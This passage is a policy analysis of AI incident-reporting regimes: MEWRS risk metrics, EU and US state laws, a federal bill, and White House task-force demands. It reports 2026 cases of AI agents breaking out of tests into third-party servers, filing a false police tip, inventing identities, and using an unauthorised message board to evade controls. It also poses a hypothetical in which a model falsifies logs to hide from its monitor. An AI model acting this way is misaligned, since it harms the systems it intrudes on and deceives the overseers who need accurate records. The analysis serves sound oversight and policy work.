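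Gold Eagle therefore already does much of a coordinator's work, but for software flaws, not the conduct of AI systems. In the earlier hypothetical about the testing firm, the forgotten password in the supplier's template might qualify, but the agent's decision to use it without permission probably would not. CISA now helps run the clearinghouse for software flaws but has no seat on the task force expected to examine the channels for reporting AI incidents.

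### MEWRS: adding safeguards to the reporting line

A working group may take weeks to verify a report, and the model keeps running in the meantime. Mehta's proposal, the Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System (MEWRS), adds rules for how tightly a developer should restrict a model, based on the danger it could pose. In banking, "macro-prudential" rules address dangers that build up across the whole financial system. MEWRS covers only AI systems that developers use internally, and Mehta proposes it as a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

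It has two layers. Layer A routes reports from finders through a coordinator to working groups, much as in the 2024 scheme. It accepts four kinds of report: dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as model theft, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. In Mehta's US version, BIS would receive reports and CAISI would assess them. Each working group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as cutting a system's network access.

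The coordinator would also look for the same problem at several companies. If one jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, worked on models from two laboratories within the same reporting period, the coordinator would see a pattern that neither laboratory could have seen alone.

Layer B scales safeguards by three metrics. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

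ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A is autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is reach, also from 0 to 1, and reflects how many users and other systems the model could affect compared with the most widely deployed model.

Mehta works through an invented Model X, a research agent used inside a major laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a pipeline that feeds the company's products, so its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate is:

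3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

MEWRS uses the upper ends of the ranges instead, so that a developer gains nothing by being vague:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

In the example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls in it. Mehta attributes this to the laboratory's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy, but the cause seems to be reach. Using the upper value for reach with autonomy held at 0.70 gives 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is already in the strictest tier, whereas using the upper value for autonomy with reach held at 0.15 gives only about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

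The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, multiplied by weights for their independence and their access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

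The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X has had too little testing. The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Model X scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75 because its behaviour deteriorates on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The laboratory must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product pipeline until an independent audit is complete, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated them on real systems.

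The incidents of 2026 show a weakness in the formula. Whoever scores a model's reach has to know what the model can access. Anthropic and Irregular believed the models in the April tests were offline, so they would have entered a reach close to zero and obtained an ECAR close to zero. Mehta addresses part of this problem by setting a small minimum reach for highly capable models and rescoring them when their connections change. But rescoring depends on someone noticing the change, and nobody noticed it in April.

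Autonomy and reach are also measured relative to the rest of the industry, so a model can appear safer without changing. If a rival's more autonomous system pushed Model X's upper autonomy value down from 0.85 to 0.60, Model X's ECAR would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁵ and it would leave the strictest tier. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for an industry-wide measure, and a separate rule would tighten safeguards whenever the whole industry advanced quickly. The pilot would need to test whether these two effects balance out.

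In MEWRS, Layer A carries reports and Layer B sets safeguards, and both would apply to the same working system at the same time. Neither layer shows whether a message is an official warning with a government's authority or an experimental one.

### Warnings between developers

A jailbreak or badly built test found at one company may well exist at another, and a direct warning is faster than one sent through a government. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement is in force, but it is voluntary and does not include developers outside the Forum. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members share.

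OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records, the clearest example in 2026 of one developer's experience prompting another to act. A private message might have had the same effect on Anthropic, but it would not have reached smaller developers, universities and testing firms with similar set-ups.

Companies also hesitate to share because they compete. Details of a new capability can reveal a trade secret, and exchanges between rivals can breach competition law. In 2014 US authorities assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise competition concerns. It is harder to extend that assurance to findings about AI capabilities, since they show how far ahead a rival is. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a narrow legal protection for safety information. Congress could pass it, or the Federal Trade Commission could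 offer it in a letter promising not to take action.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Led by the Department of Homeland Security, it would share information about threats to AI security among operators of critical infrastructure. Other industries have long had such centres, usually run by the private sector. The AI-ISAC remains a plan, and Gold Eagle has since taken on part of the work it might have done. A centre that accepted reports on every kind of AI risk could receive so many that urgent ones would be delayed. For this reason, the 2024 scheme covered only a short list of dangerous capabilities.

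### One coordinator or several channels

The best argument for a single coordinator is that some dangers show up only when somebody compares reports, as with the shared supplier in the invented case of the testing firm. A single office also gives finders one address and one form. It makes clear who is responsible if nobody acts on a report, whereas with five recipients, each can assume that another is dealing with it.

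Concentrating the reports in one small office also has drawbacks. If its fifteen people fall behind, every report is late. The office would hold descriptions of the most dangerous abilities of every leading model, which would make it an obvious target for spies. It could also disappear. The mandatory reports to BIS rested on an executive order that a new president revoked on his first day. Mehta concludes that a system that depends on a single order is fragile.

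Mehta also warns that the government itself might misuse the coordinator, a danger that many proposals overlook. Officials could use safety reports to watch what companies are building, press them to help the intelligence services or punish those out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include limiting by law how officials may use the data, collecting as little of it as possible, requiring outside oversight and having the system expire unless legislators renew it. These would reduce the risk, though a government determined to abuse the system might ignore the limits.

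A coordinator outside government would avoid some of this. Kraprayoon and colleagues name two possible hosts: MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Either could probably start sooner than a new federal office but couldn't compel developers to report. Bollinger and colleagues want independent monitoring spread across several countries and funded by neither governments nor AI companies. This monitoring would continue if US policy changed, but it would have to rely mainly on public traces or whatever private data companies agreed to share.

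Receiving reports and comparing them are separate jobs, so different bodies can do them. The 2024 scheme treats reporting to its coordinator as the minimum and lets companies contact agencies directly as well. A finder could tell the owner of a compromised server at once and send the coordinator a copy. A slow coordinator would then delay the comparison but not the first repair. However, three bodies may end up with different versions of one event, and an analyst could mistake them for three incidents unless every copy carries the same reference number.

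## What the law requires developers to report, and how fast

No AI law clearly required most of the notifications that followed the incidents of 2026. As of December 2026, the European Union and California impose reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had passed no comparable law as of mid-September.

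The three state laws follow the same template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The reporting rules of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed in July 2026. The table compares these laws with the EU's rules, two kinds of general US disclosure law, and a federal bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

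| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What starts the clock | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
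| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Serious incident, graded by type | As for Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Developer learns of its model's involvement | None of its own | Yes, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident | Set by national law | Not in practice |
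| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | No, from 1 January 2027 |
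| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| SEC rule | Public companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | The public, through a filing | 4 business days | Company decides the incident is material | Ordinary securities enforcement | Yes |
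| State data-breach laws | Companies that suffer a breach | Exposure of certain personal data | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Moran bill | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Commerce Department | 7 days | Discovery | None announced | No, a bill |

All three state laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone.

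### What counts as an incident in the three states

A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
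- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

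So near misses count only when they involve deception. The theft of a leading model's weights doesn't have to be reported until someone is injured or a catastrophe follows, although a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft. The 24-hour rule has the same limit, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If testers find that a model is about to cause its first injury, and the model hasn't deceived its developer, the wording doesn't clearly require them to tell anyone.

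Models used only inside the company count as frontier models if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because the definition depends on training compute and not on release. The states' reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule.

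The computing threshold leaves out smaller models, even capable ones. The false murder tip in Philadelphia came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that regulators should look instead at a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, so such a worm apparently doesn't require a model above the threshold.

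Matias and Zhang also want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, because a developer that releases its model's weights often can't see what happens to the model afterwards. The state laws require only the developer to report, not a testing firm, a cloud provider or a business that runs the model. If one of them doesn't tell the developer about an incident, the developer's reporting deadline may never start to run.

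Any company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the fines apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The state attorney general can sue over an unreported incident only after finding out about it, and none of the three laws requires anyone to search the developer's logs for unreported incidents.

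### The broader definition that New York dropped

New York's legislature first passed a much wider test. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a "safety incident" as including an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as the model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the controls on it. National Law Review also lists the theft or escape of model weights. Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably have qualified.

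The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, moved closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same four-part definition as SB 53, and LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) lists that Assembly bill as identical to the Senate bill that became law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the figure that the insurance publisher IRMI gives for the final act.

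The legislature had reason to narrow the test, but it could have done so by dropping "unauthorized use" and keeping control failures. The test covered any unauthorized use of a model, which, read literally, includes every customer who breaks the terms of service, and a small office could be overwhelmed by those reports. New York and Illinois instead copied California's definition. A shared definition lets a developer prepare one analysis for three states, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model emerging. But the three laws now share the same gap, so an incident that falls outside one will usually fall outside all three.

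### When the clock starts

None of the state reporting deadlines is counted from the date of the incident. It took 81 days for the Philadelphia police to hear of the false tip, and a reporting deadline could have shortened only the last nine. A developer that seldom reads its logs can go a long time without discovering an incident, and so without missing a deadline.

SB 53 offers an indirect remedy. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and California can fine it for not following that framework. If a developer promised to review its test logs every day and didn't, the state could fine it even if no reporting deadline had passed. This works only if the promise is specific. Illinois will require a similar framework from 2028, with a yearly independent audit.

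The laws differ on what a developer must know before the reporting period begins. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it had at first discovered only odd traffic and needed three weeks of analysis to learn what it meant. Illinois mostly rules out that argument by starting its 72 hours when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York has the same test but adds an alternative, 72 hours from determining that one has occurred. A developer might claim this second date, since it normally comes later. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test nearly pointless, so a court would probably reject it.

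The 2026 cases show roughly how these deadlines would work in practice, leaving aside whether the events would have qualified for reporting. Anthropic had the police tip for nine days, which would have met California's deadline but missed the other two. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, so it would have missed a 72-hour deadline and might have missed a 15-day one.

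Reporting quickly is easier because the first report can be very short. On the states' forms, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. They may amend the report when they learn more, but they don't have to. But a developer could complete the form without naming the organisation its model had attacked, the weakness it had used or anyone else at risk, so an agency that wanted to warn others would have to ask the developer for those details.

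### The EU's two duties and its code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

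A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is broader than the American definition, since one serious injury or one breach of fundamental-rights law is enough, but it still applies only after one of these outcomes has occurred.

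"Without undue delay" leaves room for argument. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, replaces it with fixed periods:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself;
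- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

Developers have five days to report a break-in and ten to report a death, possibly because a break-in can still be spreading, so other organisations gain more from an early report. The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Near misses appear in reports only as background, where they help to explain a serious incident. The Code leaves unclear how its five-day category fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, which might not cover a break-in that did no serious harm.

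The European rules are weakest on internal models. Article 55 applies to models placed on the EU market, so a model that exists only in a laboratory may fall outside it. An internal version of a model already on sale is harder to exclude.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Its deadlines are in the table, but they have little practical effect yet because the obligations on providers of these systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay doesn't affect Article 55.

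### What US federal law requires

In an explainer of 16 September 2026, CNA found no broad federal rule requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deception by their models when these have not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it. The SI Force's October demand that developers report incidents, which the next section examines, came from the administration, not from a new act of Congress.

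Some general laws also apply to AI incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company.

The four days run from when the company decides the incident is material, not from the attack. The SEC expects the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay but sets no fixed number of days for it. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so if a developer's model breaks into another firm, that firm may have to file. The developer generally would not have to, unless the attack also endangered its own systems. A privately held developer has no such duty in either case.

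All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as health care and finance. These laws were written to protect the people whose data leaked, not to warn anyone that a model has learned to escape its test environment, and a notice could satisfy them without mentioning AI.

After an incident, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, for instance by concealing known dangers, and the Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer-crime statutes. Either threat might make a developer more careful about what it says in public, but neither sets a deadline for disclosing anything.

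### Representative Moran's bill

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would create a federal reporting duty where none now exists. According to the announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, the Commerce Department would designate models whose capabilities could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it and add further information as it became available.

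The department would have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees within 48 hours in the most serious cases, including evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously or seriously endanger public safety. If the 48 hours start when the developer reports, Congress would hear no later than nine days after discovery. The announcement does not shorten the developer's seven-day deadline when the danger is immediate.

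The list of reportable events matches what went wrong in 2026 much more closely than the state definitions do. It includes models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of stronger ones. None of these has to cause an injury to be reportable. Several are findings about what a model can do, which the state laws mostly ignore.

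Under the bill, the department would set the thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. A threshold based on capability could cover a small but dangerous model that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss. But it could take a long time to write, and a new model might be in internal use for months before anyone designated it.

Moran has introduced the bill in the House, but it is not law. CNA's September account describes federal legislation of this kind as introduced but mentions no general reporting system in operation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and a member would have to introduce it again.

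California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but more than twice as long as New York's 72 hours. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline and would accept a federal rule only if it required independent audits as well. If the bill passed, a developer might therefore satisfy California with a federal report and still owe separate reports to New York and Illinois, unless Congress overrode the state laws.

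The state provisions also extend to federal guidance documents. If a state designated a voluntary federal guide and a developer chose to comply through it, failing to follow the guide would violate state law. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October would first have to meet the equivalence test, and guidance that leaves reporting voluntary seems unlikely to pass.

### One break-in, tested against every rule

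Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model on its own computers. Training the model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. During the test, the model finds a forgotten password, logs in to a server belonging to a haulage company in California, copies some delivery schedules and stops. Nobody is injured, and the haulage company doesn't notice. An engineer at the developer finds the login in the logs on Monday 14 December 2026.

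| Rule | Must anyone report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No injury or catastrophe, and the model did not deceive its developer |
| New York and Illinois | No, and the same facts would not count in January | Same definition as California |
| EU Article 55 and the Code | Possibly, within 5 days for a signatory | The Code lists cyberattacks, but this one did little harm and the model is not on the market |
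| EU Article 73 | No | A general test model is not a high-risk system, and the high-risk rules do not yet apply |
| SEC rule | Probably not | The developer's own systems are safe, and a few schedules are unlikely to matter to the haulage company's investors |
| State data-breach laws | No | Delivery schedules are not protected personal data |
| Moran bill, if enacted | Probably, within 7 days | The break-in may show evasion of oversight or a dangerous hacking ability |

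The developer therefore has no clear legal duty under these rules to tell the state, the public or the haulage company. California might learn of the event from the next quarterly summary, but only if the developer had assessed it as part of a catastrophic risk from internal use. The voluntary US practices fit this case best. They treat such a login as a control incident and recommend telling the system's owner.

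The answer could be different if the model had also falsified its activity log to hide the login from the developer's monitor. That would be deception against the developer, and the exemption for tests designed to provoke the behaviour probably wouldn't apply, because the test was about hacking, not deception. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, the report to California would be due by 29 December. If the developer discovered the deception in January instead, it would have three days to report to Illinois, and three to report to New York if the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly there.

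The state definition covers only deception against the developer, so it excludes the false identities that Mythos 5 invented in the UK AI Security Institute's test, which were plainly deceptive but aimed at outsiders. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used in July is a harder case. Using it got around a control, but lawyers could disagree about whether it was a "deceptive technique".

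Suppose instead that the files contained customers' names and Social Security numbers. A data-breach law would probably apply, and the duty to tell those customers would fall mainly on the haulage company, which held the data. But the haulage company doesn't know about the break-in. In practice, the customers would be notified only if the developer told the company, and no AI law in the table requires the developer to do that. If the company were publicly listed and the stolen data mattered to its investors, its SEC filing would also depend on the developer telling it.

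If the intrusion had disabled a warning system and injured a driver, the state definition would cover it as a loss of control causing bodily injury. The model, the password and the missed network limit would be the same whether or not a driver was injured, so the information would be just as useful to the next company with a forgotten password.

### What the receiving agency must do next

A report that reaches a state agency may go no further. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The statute does not require anyone to tell the victim, other developers with the same weakness,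 or the public.

New York's office may send reports to other governmental entities, a wider group than California's list, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Illinois requires developers to report to its emergency agency and its attorney general at the same time, so neither office has to wait for the other to forward the report. Both must review what they receive, but any further sharing is also discretionary.

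Under the 24-hour rule, a developer sends an urgent report to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, which may be a local police force with no AI specialists. California's law does not require that force to inform the Office of Emergency Services. It is also unclear whether the urgent report replaces the ordinary one or is required in addition to it, so a careful developer would send both.

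The public gets an annual summary. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. All three states must anonymize and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The summaries might show whether incidents are becoming more common, but the definition of an incident is so narrow that the early totals could easily be zero. An event in February 2027 might not appear in California's summary until January 2028, far too late to warn anyone.

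An agency that had to publish every report at once could alert attackers to a weakness before anyone had repaired it, and developers would write their reports with that in mind. But an agency can be required to pass on a report without publishing it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident reported to them, although this will have no practical effect until there are high-risk providers to report one. Moran's 48-hour rule would similarly require the Commerce Department to pass reports to Congress, but his bill would allow but not require the department to share them with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Neither Article 73 nor the 48-hour rule guarantees that the owner of a compromised system will be told.

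One Illinois provision could help the state contact developers. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a statement with the emergency agency naming three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering official inquiries under the act. The agency may fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. If one company's report suggested that others had the same problem, the agency would at least have contacts at the other large developers.

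## Orders, liability relief and confidentiality

The developer in the haulage example knows about a break-in that the victim has not noticed, and no AI law clearly requires it to tell anyone. Whether it warns anyone then depends on what it expects to happen if it does. In autumn 2026 the US government demanded such reports, then published voluntary advice on making them, and then discussed shielding some companies from the legal consequences of an attack. Aviation has instead relied since the 1970s on confidential reports to a body that cannot punish the people who send them.

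### Why a company may keep quiet

A possible plaintiff can learn from a report whom to sue. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) notes that a plaintiff could sue the company that created a rogue agent, the company that deployed it or the company it breached, and that one incident could lead to several claims. The haulage company's own customers might sue it, so it too has a reason to stay silent.

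No one can confidently predict how such cases would end, and existing law may give no clear answer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, rely on the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), or pass new federal laws. The anti-hacking statute is mainly aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, so it is hard to apply to a developer that believed its agent was offline.

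Disclosure can also damage the reputation of whichever company searches its records most thoroughly. Anthropic's October disclosures drew a public rebuke from the White House the same day. A rival that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. A detailed report may also show competitors what an unreleased model can do.

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. An engineer could reasonably have taken the false police tip for a badly designed test.

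Staying silent about an incident is also risky, because outsiders may find it first, and the company then has to explain the delay as well as the incident. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI firms disclosed some of the year's breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

An example with invented figures shows how these motives combine. Suppose reporting a break-in would cost the developer $3 million in lawsuits and lost business, and concealing it would cost $20 million if it came out. Concealment is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 15%, since 15% of $20 million is $3 million. A government can change the result by making reporting cheaper, concealment more expensive or discovery more likely. Companies don't decide purely on money, though, and Anthropic reported cases that outsiders might never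 have found.

### A demand with no stated penalty

On 9 October 2026 the SI Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures with a statement to the whole industry. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, the force said that notification and repair were mandatory and a critical national security duty. It expected companies to report incidents immediately, compensate those harmed and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Clayton, the chair, also demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with the affected parties and the public.

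The statement warned that delayed notification would "not be tolerated". *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

The force has no evident power to supply them itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities, neither of which includes writing binding rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which would put its 120-day deadline at 12 February 2027. According to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

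Some members do have legal powers through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, one of the four leaders, chairs the FTC, which had confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating leading AI companies. Another leader, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said developers must notify the government of problems, and pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as ways to hold them accountable. He also wanted the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims independently.

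In the hypothetical calculation, the October demand makes concealment riskier, but no company can calculate by how much. The added risk may be enough to persuade a large developer to disclose if it has government contracts and an FTC investigation to worry about. It is less likely to persuade a small testing firm, which can't tell whether its own odd login is the kind of event the White House meant.

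Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the force, is responsible for turning the demand into a reporting system. Stan writes that the system should give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. CNA, citing an official statement, reported that on 12 November Michael told the force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, work that was still under way.

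### What the voluntary practices ask companies to report

One week after the force called notification a duty, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices that leave much of it to companies' discretion. National Law Review summarises the three that deal with reporting:

- Companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. They should give those parties' responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with other companies in the supply chain.
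- They should meet every legal reporting duty first, including reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA and the police. After that, they may send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.
- They should inform the public when and where the law requires it. An independent forensic audit is advisable.

The practices cover cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks a system, but also any "SI control incident", in which the AI system itself causes the trouble. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or carries out a financial transaction.

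Two careful companies could still disagree about what counts as a control incident, because the agent's actions must be "significant" and the operator's limits can be implicit. In the police-tip case, the model contacted an outside body, which sounds like one of the examples, but Anthropic had told it to invent tasks on web pages and perform them. One reviewer might find an implicit rule against lying to the police, while another might conclude that the model had followed its instructions.

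The practices also differ in scope from Michael's planned system. They exclude jailbreaks as instructed actions, so if that system accepts jailbreaks, a developer could have an event that belongs there but not in the other channel.

National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and their definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would give the voluntary guidance some force, since a company that ignored it would look careless in court. But it would also make reporting riskier, because an engineer who writes "SI control incident" on a form has applied a government definition that a plaintiff can quote.

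The same article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, because the practices don't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is sensible for the company, but it may make the warning less informative. The agencies want voluntary reports to explain why the agent acted as it did, and that explanation is the part a lawyer would most want to keep privileged.

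In November NIST published the findings of its May workshop on incident management, which more than 400 people attended. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents. They also wanted contracts to include notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence, because cloud providers, resellers and other vendors may hold records investigators need.

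Contracts could bind companies long before Congress acts. A developer could require its testing firm to report any unexpected login within a day, and could sue if the firm didn't. But a contract protects only the companies that sign it, and the haulage company has no contract with the developer or the testing firm. NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response to cover harm from misuse and malfunction as well as cyberattacks, but companies still wouldn't be required to follow it.

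### Who would benefit from the liability relief

The administration's tone changed on 12 November, when the SI Force discussed reducing companies' legal exposure to encourage reports of AI-driven attacks. Accounts differ on which companies it meant.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the force advised agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Officials thought the agencies' existing standards for regulatory action might be out of date and might deter companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg's account relies on one official, whom it did not name because the meeting was closed.

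CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, describes options for helping critical infrastructure providers disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller similarly writes that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

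The evidence that the relief covers victims is stronger, since it includes an attributable statement, but the force may have meant to cover developers too. If the relief protects only victims, a power company that suffers an AI-driven attack has less to fear from its regulator when it reports, but the developer whose agent carried out the attack has no more financial reason to report than before. If the relief also protects developers, it lowers their cost of reporting. In the invented figures, a fall in that cost from $3 million to $1 million would make reporting the cheaper choice whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%.

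Neither CNA nor Shorouk News mentions a rule that a company must report to qualify for leniency. Without one, a company could stay silent, be found out and still ask for leniency. Granting it would reduce the penalty without bringing in any information.

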